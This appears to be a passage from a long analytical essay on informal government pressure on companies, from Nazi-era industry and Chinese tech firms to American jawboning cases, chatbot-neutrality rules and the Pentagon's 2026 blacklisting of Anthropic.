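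Hayes (2009), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, calls these claims half-truths. He agrees that the regime preferred inducements, but argues that a few seizures, including that of Junkers, showed other executives what could happen if they refused. In 1937 Göring took iron ore fields from the steel companies after threatening to prosecute their leaders for economic sabotage. A group of industrialists met privately in October 1938, after Göring had threatened to put a state commissioner in charge of the economy. One of them, probably the steel executive Ernst Poensgen, wrote afterwards that expropriation would be unavoidable if their work did not satisfy the state. During the war the regime also removed several chief executives, including the aircraft makers Willy Messerschmitt and Ernst Heinkel.

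Hayes also describes plans that companies could not carry out. The chemical company Degussa applied in early 1939 to build two plants for its main commercial products, and the responsible official withheld permits and materials for three years. The chairmen of Degussa and its larger rival IG Farben tried to cut spending but failed, partly because some of their own managers preferred to expand with government support, which gave the state allies inside the firms without its having to appoint anyone.

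Hayes has the stronger case about large companies. Poensgen's note is good evidence because he wrote it at the time for his colleagues, when he had no need of an excuse. It also shows why counting seizures understates the pressure, since a government that has frightened industrialists has less reason to seize their firms. But fear of expropriation was only one motive. Hayes thinks executives worried more about losing business to rivals that the state favoured, and industrialists gave the Nazi party large sums in February 1933, before it had taken over any of their firms. According to the Jewish Book Council's review of his later book, *Profits and Persecution* (2025), Hayes found that big business never raised any material objection to Hitler's plans.

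### Ant, Alibaba and the one per cent share

In the autumn of 2020 Ant Group, which runs the Chinese payment app Alipay, was about to raise some $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Ant and its affiliate Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech and said Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start.

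The exchange cited the meeting and changes in regulation. The case for tighter rules was serious, because Ant arranged enormous numbers of loans while banks and other investors carried about 98 per cent of the lending. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of their joint loans. But regulators already knew how Ant's loans worked when they approved the sale in October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had personally decided to stop the sale after the speech.

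In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for preventing merchants from selling on rival platforms. This penalty looks much more like ordinary regulation than the halted share sale does. It was based on a public competition law, and the fine was 4 per cent of Alibaba's domestic sales, below the legal maximum of 10 per cent. The regulator also fined the delivery company Meituan for similar conduct six months later. Alibaba accepted the decision at once, so no court reviewed it.

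Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months. In January 2023 Ant announced a reorganisation that cut his voting power from just over half to about 6 per cent. The founders of two other internet companies, ByteDance and Pinduoduo, gave up their top posts in 2021. Both gave reasons other than Ma's experience, and it is hard to know how much it influenced them or the large donations that Chinese technology firms announced that year. Every founder could see from Ma's case the risk of criticising regulators, who could hardly have issued a formal order telling them all to stop.

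As this campaign eased, the state began to take "golden shares", small holdings with special rights, in more internet companies. Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Fall After Report Beijing Taking Golden Shares* (2023) described them as a possible tool of influence over the longer term. The British government had already used golden shares in the 1980s to keep a veto over companies it had privatised, and Hayes describes a German oil company, founded in 1941, in which the state held shares with multiple votes.

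On 4 January 2023 an entity under a fund set up by China's internet regulator took a 1 per cent stake in an Alibaba subsidiary, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). The subsidiary appointed a new director, who had the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. People familiar with the deal said it was meant to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser.

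A shareholder with 1 per cent of the votes and no special rights cannot decide anything, so the rights attached to a share matter far more than its size. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to demand a board seat and the right to review content. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that golden shares in ByteDance and Sina, the company behind the social network Weibo, let the government appoint a director and veto important decisions. A director can object to a planned product that a regulator relying on orders would often not learn about until launch.

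Companies can benefit too, since a golden share can help a firm obtain licences, according to Inquirer Business' *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units*. They can also bargain a little. NZ Herald reported that Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, wanted a government body from its home city of Shenzhen, instead of the Beijing fund, to hold the golden share in it. On the four questions, golden shares do best on equal treatment. Oster and Osawa's *After Beijing Takes ByteDance Board Seat, Tencent and Alibaba May Be Next* describes the ByteDance stake as part of a wider effort to oversee all social media and news. But the terms of many deals are secret, and a company that refuses one still needs licences from the same government.

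The Communist Party also has its own organisations inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate party activities, and party rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work. According to official figures, 73 per cent of private firms had one by the end of 2017. In state-owned companies, party committees help decide major questions. In private companies, their formal task is to guide the firm in following the law and party policy, and many of them mainly organise study sessions. After regulators closed a popular ByteDance joke app in 2018, the company's founder publicly promised to strengthen its party work and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

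The city of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, went further in 2019 and assigned officials to 100 local companies. The city said the officials would help the firms deal with the government. They could also tell the government about the firms' activities, which it has to know about before it can forbid them.

### VKontakte, Yandex and the Navalny app

Pavel Durov founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in 2006. During protests over the December 2011 parliamentary election, the FSB security service asked him to block opposition groups, and he publicly refused. In April 2013 the investment fund United Capital Partners bought 48 per cent of the company from his co-founders. Durov sold his own 12 per cent in January 2014 to a business partner of Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin. That April he revealed that he had refused to give the FSB data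 on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups, or to close a group supporting the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The company dismissed him within a week, and he left Russia.

VKontakte said Durov had resigned in March and failed to withdraw his resignation properly. The fund denied acting for the Kremlin, and it had a business quarrel with him over Telegram, the messaging service he had started while running VKontakte. There is no public proof that officials ordered his removal, but they benefited from it. Durov could refuse each demand, so replacing him helped the FSB more than winning any single dispute would have. Usmanov's company, Mail.ru, took full control of VKontakte that September. Russian courts later convicted many people over posts on the network, and in 2018 Mail.ru called for an amnesty for them. In December 2021 companies linked to the state gas producer Gazprom gained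 control, and the son of a senior Kremlin official became chief executive.

Yandex, Russia's leading search company, gave up control in stages. In 2009 it sold a golden share to the state bank Sberbank for one euro, which let the bank block the sale of a large stake. Ten years later a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20 per cent. Yandex, whose parent company was Dutch and traded in New York, then gave the golden share to a new foundation that could nominate two of the twelve directors and block transfers of Russian users' data. The member of parliament withdrew the bill. Both the bill and the foundation had the stated aim of protecting national interests and Russians' data, and many democracies would also accept that as a reason to review foreign ownership. But the timing of the withdrawal makes the bill look like a bargaining tool.

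After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Yandex sold its news service and home page to VKontakte's parent company. In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the rest of the Russian business for about $5 billion to a group that included Russian managers and a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil. Russian rules required such sales to be discounted by at least half. The Dutch company kept a few foreign businesses, took the name Nebius and now rents out computing power for AI. Yandex's owners had commercial reasons to leave, since Western sanctions and the war had made the old structure unworkable, and no single order broke up the company.

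The Russian government could not replace the owners of Apple or Google, so it threatened their employees. Before the parliamentary election of September 2021, Navalny's team released an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. A court had declared Navalny's organisations extremist in June, and the authorities called the app illegal election interference. Apple and Google resisted until 17 September, the first day of voting, when both removed it. *The New York Times* reported that officials had named individual employees they would prosecute. *The Washington Post* later reported that FSB agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to have the app removed. Google moved her to a hotel, and the agents came to her room there.

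This case shows why it is not enough to ask whether a firm can bear the consequences of refusing. Google could easily have paid any fine a Russian court was likely to impose, and losing its Russian business would have done it little damage. But the person at risk of prison was its executive, not the managers in California who had to decide. A law signed two months earlier required large foreign internet companies to open offices in Russia. Its supporters said it would make the companies answerable to Russian users, but it also gave the police more people to threaten. Google moved most of its Russian staff abroad in 2022.

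### Intel and Nvidia

On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded the resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, over Tan's past investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later and kept his job. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would take 9.9 per cent of its shares for $8.9 billion. Nearly all of that money was grants the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The administration said the stake would strengthen domestic chipmaking and give taxpayers a share of the gains.

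The US government has less formal control over Intel than Chinese regulators have over an Alibaba subsidiary with a golden share. It has no board seat, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. (It did take a golden share in the steelmaker US Steel in June 2025, with a veto over some plant closures.) But the government is now Intel's shareholder as well as its regulator and customer, so an Intel executive who angers the president risks trouble in all three relationships.

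The answers to the four questions are mixed for Intel's deal. Congress had authorised the grants in a public law, but that law did not provide for exchanging grants for shares. Intel consented, so no court reviewed the terms beforehand. The government did not then demand shares from TSMC or Micron, which had won similar grants. Intel had lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and could not afford to give up the money. It also negotiated while the job of its chief executive, Tan, was in doubt, though none of this proves that Trump used the threat to Tan to obtain the stake.

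The US government gained a financial interest in the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, without owning shares in the company. In April 2025 the administration effectively stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. In August it offered export licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and Nvidia's rival AMD accepted the same terms. In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. The administration argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and that the United States deserved a share of the proceeds.

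The arrangement treated Nvidia and AMD equally, which counts in its favour. But its legal basis was poor, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia could have sued, but doing so would have risked its licences. In January 2026 the administration gave the 25 per cent charge a firmer legal basis by collecting it as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The payments also give the government a financial reason to approve exports that its security officials may want to stop.

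Protecting a chief executive can be as useful to a government as removing one. On 23 November 2026 Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and Trump claimed credit, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Huang had resigned less than two weeks earlier, after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). NPR also reported that the board cited input from the government in saying his return posed no national security risk.

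The president's claim that he saved Huang's job is weak evidence that he did. The board also had a good reason to want the government's view, since Nvidia's chips are subject to export controls and the concern was about espionage. But a court could hardly review an assurance of this kind, and a rival company in similar trouble could not count on getting one. If Huang believes he owes his position to the president, Nvidia may do the government favours without being asked. Huang still faces scrutiny despite the president's support. He testified before the Senate on 3 December, and lawmakers signalled that their investigation would continue, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

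### Soft nationalization of AI developers

Full nationalization of an AI developer would mean that the government bought or seized the company. Soft nationalization can proceed one decision at a time. The government might begin by receiving reports on new models, then station officials at the company, approve its customers and finally choose its executives. Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, classified economies separately by who owns property and by whether the state plans production. A government can likewise take over a single firm's decisions without acquiring its shares.

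American regulators already use several of these methods in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. In September 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced both chief executives. The nuclear inspectors raise little concern about political subservience because their powers are public and limited and every plant has them. Stationing an official at an AI company would be much more worrying if the terms were secret and only companies that had criticised the administration had to accept one.

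The debate over nationalizing AI developers became more urgent in 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judges that the United States is not close to formal nationalization but that soft nationalization is "already underway". It expects the government to start with testing and reporting, then set conditions on releases, and later draw developers into classified work and decide who gets scarce hardware. Seizure would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis came. Its examples of possible triggers include a model with dangerous new abilities, heavy military reliance on private models and a Chinese breakthrough. Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI developers in early June, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization".

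The article is convincing on the direction of policy but less so on how far that policy has gone. Much of what it describes is voluntary testing, which a company can in principle stop, and it acknowledges that the June executive order rejected a licensing system for frontier models. A state shareholding or a power to approve chief executives would be a much clearer sign of control. The article argues that China's government has less need to seize AI developers because it can already steer them through registration, computing power, state customers and party channels. It also says that nationalizing a developer would be risky for Beijing, since the company could lose its best researchers and fall behind.

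Jhallard makes a similar argument about the United States. In the blogger's hypothetical scenario, investors lose confidence in a company that is fighting the government, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it and demands board seats in return. Classified projects then divide staff with security clearances from those without, customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company whose models are no longer among the best. The most valuable researchers can leave because many are already rich and California law lets them join a competitor at once.

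The German cases are a partial answer to this argument. Junkers and Ullstein both grew after the state had driven out their owners. But Milch wanted thousands of aircraft that engineers already knew how to build. Hugo Junkers had warned the two officials who made him give up his shares that the firm could lose its character as a research enterprise. A government could probably take over an AI developer and keep running its existing models for surveillance or propaganda. But if it wanted the best model two years later, it would have to persuade researchers to stay or prevent them from leaving. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

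## Informal threats, licences and market access

The travel advice to Chinese researchers was reportedly guidance rather than a published ban, which makes it hard to appeal. Officials in democracies also use requests and warnings to get companies to do things the law would not let officials order. A request is most effective when the official controls something the company is waiting for, such as a licence, a merger approval or a contract.

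In September 2025 Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American television stations, objected on a podcast to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Carr said that companies could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival for $6.2 billion, announced that it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it. Carr had no power to cancel a comedy show and had issued no order. Nexstar said it decided without any contact with the FCC. That may be true, but Carr had spoken in public, so Nexstar's managers could know what he wanted without such contact. After a public outcry, ABC brought the programme back within a week.

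Courts normally review an official's decision by asking whether the official had the power to make it. After an informal request, the only visible decision is the company's own, and a company seldom wants to sue an official whose approval it needs. The person who loses most may not know that an official was involved. When Facebook disabled a group that shared sightings of immigration officers in Chicago in October 2025, it told the organiser, Kassandra Rosado, that the group had repeatedly broken its rules. She could not easily have sued Facebook, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, and federal law gives platforms broad immunity for removing posts. An American user in her position has to sue the officials and prove that they caused the removal, often with evidence that only the officials and the company hold.

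### Persuasion and coercion in American law

The leading American case arose from a commission that Rhode Island set up in 1956 to protect young people from corrupting literature. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also gave the lists to the police, and officers visited distributors to ask what they had done about the listed titles. Although the commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, the state's main wholesaler stopped selling the titles and sent its unsold copies back to the publishers.

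In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. The wholesaler had reasonably understood the notices as threats, so its compliance was not voluntary. The case, brought by the publishers, also established that people can sue over pressure on a company that carries their speech. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the Court indicated that officials may still consult a company if they genuinely want to help it comply with the law. The Court left later courts to decide when such advice becomes a threat.

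Several appeal courts now consider four factors: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor decides a case. The test has to allow some contact between officials and companies, since a rule that treated every contact as a threat would stop a health department from telling a platform that a post gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

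In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied these ideas to a regulator with strong powers. Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, had found that an insurance policy promoted by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun lobby, broke state law. The NRA alleged that she then used the investigation against its political views. According to the complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she was less interested in pursuing other violations as long as Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The chairman of Lockton, an insurance broker, reportedly told the NRA that the firm was leaving to avoid losing its licence. Lloyd's also cut ties with the NRA, and three insurance businesses agreed to pay a total of $13.3 million in fines.

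Vullo could point to real violations, which the insurers admitted. But the complaint alleged that other organisations, including the New York State Bar Association, offered similar policies. The justices ruled unanimously that the illegality of the insurance did not protect Vullo if she had enforced the law selectively to suppress the NRA's advocacy. They also said it made no difference whether her offer to Lloyd's was a threat or an inducement. This matters for information companies because an official can promise to approve a merger as easily as threaten to refuse it.

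The case had not reached trial, so the justices had to assume that the NRA's allegations against Vullo were true and did not decide whether they were. In July 2025 an appeal court held that she was immune from damages anyway, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. An official can therefore violate the First Amendment without having to pay damages. The Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, points out that lower courts still struggle to apply *Bantam Books*.

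### Claims against the Biden administration

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) concerned pressure on social media companies over posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Missouri, Louisiana and five users sued officials of the Biden administration. The evidence included months of messages in which White House staff complained to Facebook about posts that discouraged vaccination, and one adviser wrote that the White House was considering its options. In July 2021 President Biden said platforms were killing people. A few days later, the White House communications director said the administration was reviewing the platforms' legal immunity for what their users post.

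A district judge barred many officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful speech, and an appeal court largely agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling by six votes to three, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a personal stake in the case that a court could do something about. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Justice Amy Coney Barrett observed that platforms had long acted against posts they considered false, which made it hard to show that officials had caused any particular removal. MSBA's *Murthy v. Missouri A Case of Standing* notes that because the plaintiffs also sought protection against future suppression, they had to show that the pressure was likely to affect them again. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that one of the plaintiffs had standing and that the officials' conduct was unconstitutional.

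The Court never decided whether the Biden administration had coerced anyone. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote in August 2024 that officials had repeatedly pressured his staff to censor Covid posts, including satire, and that this was wrong, but that Meta had made its own decisions to remove posts. Zuckerberg is a direct witness, but he was writing to a Republican-led committee that had subpoenaed Meta and threatened him with contempt, so he had reason to tell its members what they wanted to hear. The emails and the public remarks about immunity are better evidence. They show that officials used both arguments and hints of punishment, but not how often the hints changed a decision.

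Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that users may have no practical way to challenge such pressure unless the platforms sue. That would leave legal challenges to the companies with the most to lose from a quarrel with the government. The ruling did little to discourage Biden's opponents from applying the same kind of pressure. In November 2024, a few days before Trump chose him to lead the FCC, Carr wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Microsoft and accused their companies of taking part in a "censorship cartel". Techdirt, a technology news site, considered the threats in Carr's letters much more direct than those in the *Murthy* case.

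### ICEBlock and the Chicago Facebook group

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people anonymously report where they had seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. Apple had approved it, and it rose up the App Store charts in July 2025 after Trump administration officials criticised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging*. On 2 October the Justice Department asked Apple to remove the app, and Apple did so the same day. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed similar apps at about the same time, including Eyes Up, which people used to save and share videos of ICE operations.

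The administration said the app put officers' lives at risk. A week earlier a gunman had fired on an ICE office in Dallas, and the FBI said he had searched for apps that track the agency, so the concern had some basis. Apple said it had acted on safety information from law enforcement. But it also had commercial reasons to avoid a dispute. In August Trump had said Apple would escape a planned tariff on computer chips because it was investing in the United States. There is no public evidence that anyone mentioned tariffs when asking Apple to remove the app, but its executives were almost certainly aware of them.

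Joshua Aaron, who created ICEBlock, sued Bondi and other officials, but not Apple, in December 2025. His complaint says the removal was apparently the first time Apple had taken down an American app because the US government demanded it (Michigan Public, 2025). The government replied that Apple had its own reasons to moderate content and that Aaron could not trace the removal to officials, which is essentially the argument that succeeded in *Murthy*. Aaron says the threat of prosecution also made him abandon plans for an Android version. As of mid-November 2026, the court had not ruled on the government's request to dismiss the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

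In a parallel case that moved faster, Rosado and the company behind Eyes Up sued in Chicago in February 2026, and on 17 April Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that they were likely to win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning, which cites the kind of evidence the plaintiffs in *Murthy* had lacked, linking the companies' decisions to government pressure. Facebook's moderators had earlier removed only five posts and comments out of thousands in Rosado's group and had told her that these did not count against it. Apple had reviewed Eyes Up in August 2025 and raised no objection to its content. Both companies changed their minds immediately after officials contacted them, and Bondi and Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, publicly took credit.

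Judge Alonso acknowledged that Bondi and Noem may not have directly threatened to prosecute the companies. But they had demanded the removals, and Noem's post telling platforms to be proactive also promised to prosecute people who revealed officers' identities. Alonso found that these were thinly veiled threats of the kind that *Bantam Books* forbids. The government did not argue that the users' speech was unprotected by the First Amendment.

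In May Alonso ordered the officials to take no "formal or informal" action to pressure Facebook into suppressing the group. In August he refused to dismiss the case, and on 12 November the government agreed to a permanent injunction, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app* by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented the plaintiffs. The injunction binds only the government, so it does not require either company to carry the content.

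The Washington Times (2026) called the April ruling a mirror image of the lawsuit against the Biden administration. The legal standard is the same, but the evidence in Rosado's case was much stronger, mainly because Bondi and Noem had boasted about the removals. If they had telephoned the companies and kept quiet, Rosado would have had only Facebook's notice about broken rules as evidence. Her victory shows that Sperry was too pessimistic about users' chances in court, but it also gives officials a reason to apply pressure more discreetly.

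### Facebook's servers in Vietnam

A government that controls a country's networks can make a company's service worse without banning it. Reuters reported in April 2020 that Vietnam's state-owned telecoms companies had taken Facebook's local servers offline for about seven weeks early that year, making the site so slow that it was sometimes unusable. The companies restored the servers after Facebook agreed to restrict many more posts that the authorities considered "anti-state". Reuters relied on two unnamed people at Facebook, but the company confirmed that it had reluctantly agreed to restrict content that the government deemed illegal.

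Facebook restricted 834 items in Vietnam in the first half of 2020, up from 77 in the previous six months. It said it did so to keep its services available to millions of people who relied on them every day. The state controls Vietnam's newspapers and broadcasters, so if Facebook had left, Vietnamese people would have lost one of the few places where they could still read criticism of the government. Facebook would also have lost about $1 billion in annual revenue, according to Reuters. Both were reasons to stay, so it is hard to know how much weight the company gave to each.

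In August, after the agreement, the government asked for further restrictions. Reuters reported in November that the government had threatened to shut Facebook down altogether if the company did not comply. By giving in once, Facebook had shown officials that slowing its traffic worked. Vietnamese law also allowed the government to demand removals, but a user who lost a post because of the slowdown had no realistic way to challenge the removal in court.

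### India's portal and X

Indian officials use the Sahyog portal to send written removal notices to internet companies. The dispute is over which section of the Information Technology Act the notices rest on. Section 69A lets the central government block content on limited grounds, such as national security and public order, and requires written reasons and review by a committee. Officials who use Sahyog instead rely on Section 79, under which a platform can lose its protection from liability for users' posts if it ignores a government notice to remove unlawful material. A company that refuses is not automatically fined, but it risks being sued or prosecuted over a user's post.

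X, formerly Twitter, challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court in 2025. Its lawyers argue that authorities across India use the portal to avoid the procedure for blocking orders, as South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026) reports. The government answers that it needs to stop fraud, abuse and other illegal content quickly, and that a platform that profits from immunity should meet the conditions attached to it. The court dismissed X's petition on 24 September 2025 and said that no platform may treat the Indian market as a mere playground, according to Bar and Bench's *Social media can't be left in a state of anarchic freedom*.

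The court also held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to Indian citizens. In a statement published by The Wire, X objected that its users' voices were at the heart of the platform. Yahoo, by contrast, had been able to argue from its customers' rights in the American surveillance court. If X cannot do the same, users must bring the challenge themselves, and Singh (2026) found in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that people whose posts disappear under Section 79 have little explanation or legal recourse.

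Microsoft, Google and Meta had joined Sahyog by the time of the ruling, and X was the only major technology company that had not. X still complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 Indian removal requests it received between January and June 2025, or 91 per cent, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X cited these figures on appeal to show that it respects Indian law. The figures do not separate requests about ordinary crime from those about criticism of the government, and that breakdown would matter more than the total.

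The courts have not yet settled whether the system is lawful, and a challenge can take years. In October 2025 the government required more senior officials to sign notices and give reasons, but in February 2026 it cut the time platforms have to comply from 36 hours to three. India's Supreme Court later suspended four challenges in the Karnataka and Bombay high courts while it considered the government's request that the Supreme Court hear them instead, as Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reported. On 11 September 2026 the Bombay court indefinitely postponed two of the users' petitions, including one from the comedian Kunal Kamra, according to *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026). Meanwhile X was asking a third court, in Gujarat, to change a direction requiring the company to join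 the portal.

### What chatbots tell people about the president

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots. A conservative group had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents on their record on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers, asked for internal records about how they shaped such answers, and warned that they could lose their legal immunity. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly refused to produce a ranking. Bailey's office had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where it argued that federal officials must not pressure platforms over speech.

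A state can legitimately investigate a company that advertises a neutral product and secretly biases it. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and Bailey had no obvious way to show that a different order was correct. At least two of the four factors that courts use were present, since he had the power to sue and his letters mentioned bad consequences. No court has ruled on the letters, and Bailey left for the FBI that September.

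Pressure on a chatbot is also harder to detect than pressure on a platform. Rosado knew her group had disappeared, and the publishers in *Bantam Books* got their unsold copies back. If a developer adjusts its model to give kinder answers about a politician, no outside author loses anything, and readers have no reason to think the answers were ever different. The developer may be the only party that could sue, and it would be suing over a change it made itself.

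Two weeks after Bailey's letters, Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the model down. Guidance in December 2025 directed agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

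The case for the order is that any buyer can specify what it wants. Agencies use these models to summarise evidence and draft letters to citizens, and voters of every party pay for them. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which is a defect in a tool for government work. Under the order, suppliers can show compliance by disclosing their instructions to the model, and they can still sell anything they like to private customers. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate those private sales. American courts generally let the government decide what it pays for, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract.

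Critics reply that the condition affects more than the government's own purchases. Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* that the order did not change what companies may do but made basic ethical protections politically risky by labelling them "woke". He adds that if one company keeps its safeguards and another drops them, the second gets the contracts. The article is an opinion piece and offers little evidence that the order made any company change a model. But it is reasonable to worry that the condition will affect private customers, because training a frontier model is expensive and a developer may prefer to adjust one model for everybody instead of maintaining a separate version for officials. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside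 the programme it pays for, and a developer could argue that the condition does this.

The order's wording also weakens the comparison with ordinary purchasing. A buyer can test whether a model gets dates right, but people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer on immigration or race. The officials who judge neutrality work for a president with strong views on both. The only ideological dogma the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which the president opposes. An even-handed agency would also have to reject a model its developer had tilted towards the president. Without published tests that apply equally to every supplier, companies have to guess what will satisfy the administration. The government can do far more to punish a supplier than decline to buy, as it did in 2026 when it excluded Anthropic from defence work.

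## The United States government and Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain through supply-chain-risk designations, which are findings that a supplier's product endangers national security. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the move unprecedented. The dispute had begun over two contract clauses. Because Anthropic sued, the government had to disclose its reasons and many of its emails, so outsiders can follow the case almost day by day.

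### The contract and the deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin later set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked the model to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

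In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to trust with lethal decisions, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

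On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract. The argument was already public. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the negotiations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies if it did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin found these threats inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic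 was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. A department can need a product and distrust its maker, but it would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the army.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not in good conscience agree to the terms.

### The orders of 27 February

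At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a firm that sold boots to the army could not use Claude for its payroll. Amazon and Google, which provide much of Anthropic's computing power, are also military contractors, so full compliance could have left Anthropic unable to run its models.

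The Treasury, the State Department and the government's personnel office were among the agencies that cut off Claude within days. The State Department's internal instruction was to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS", meaning on the president's orders.

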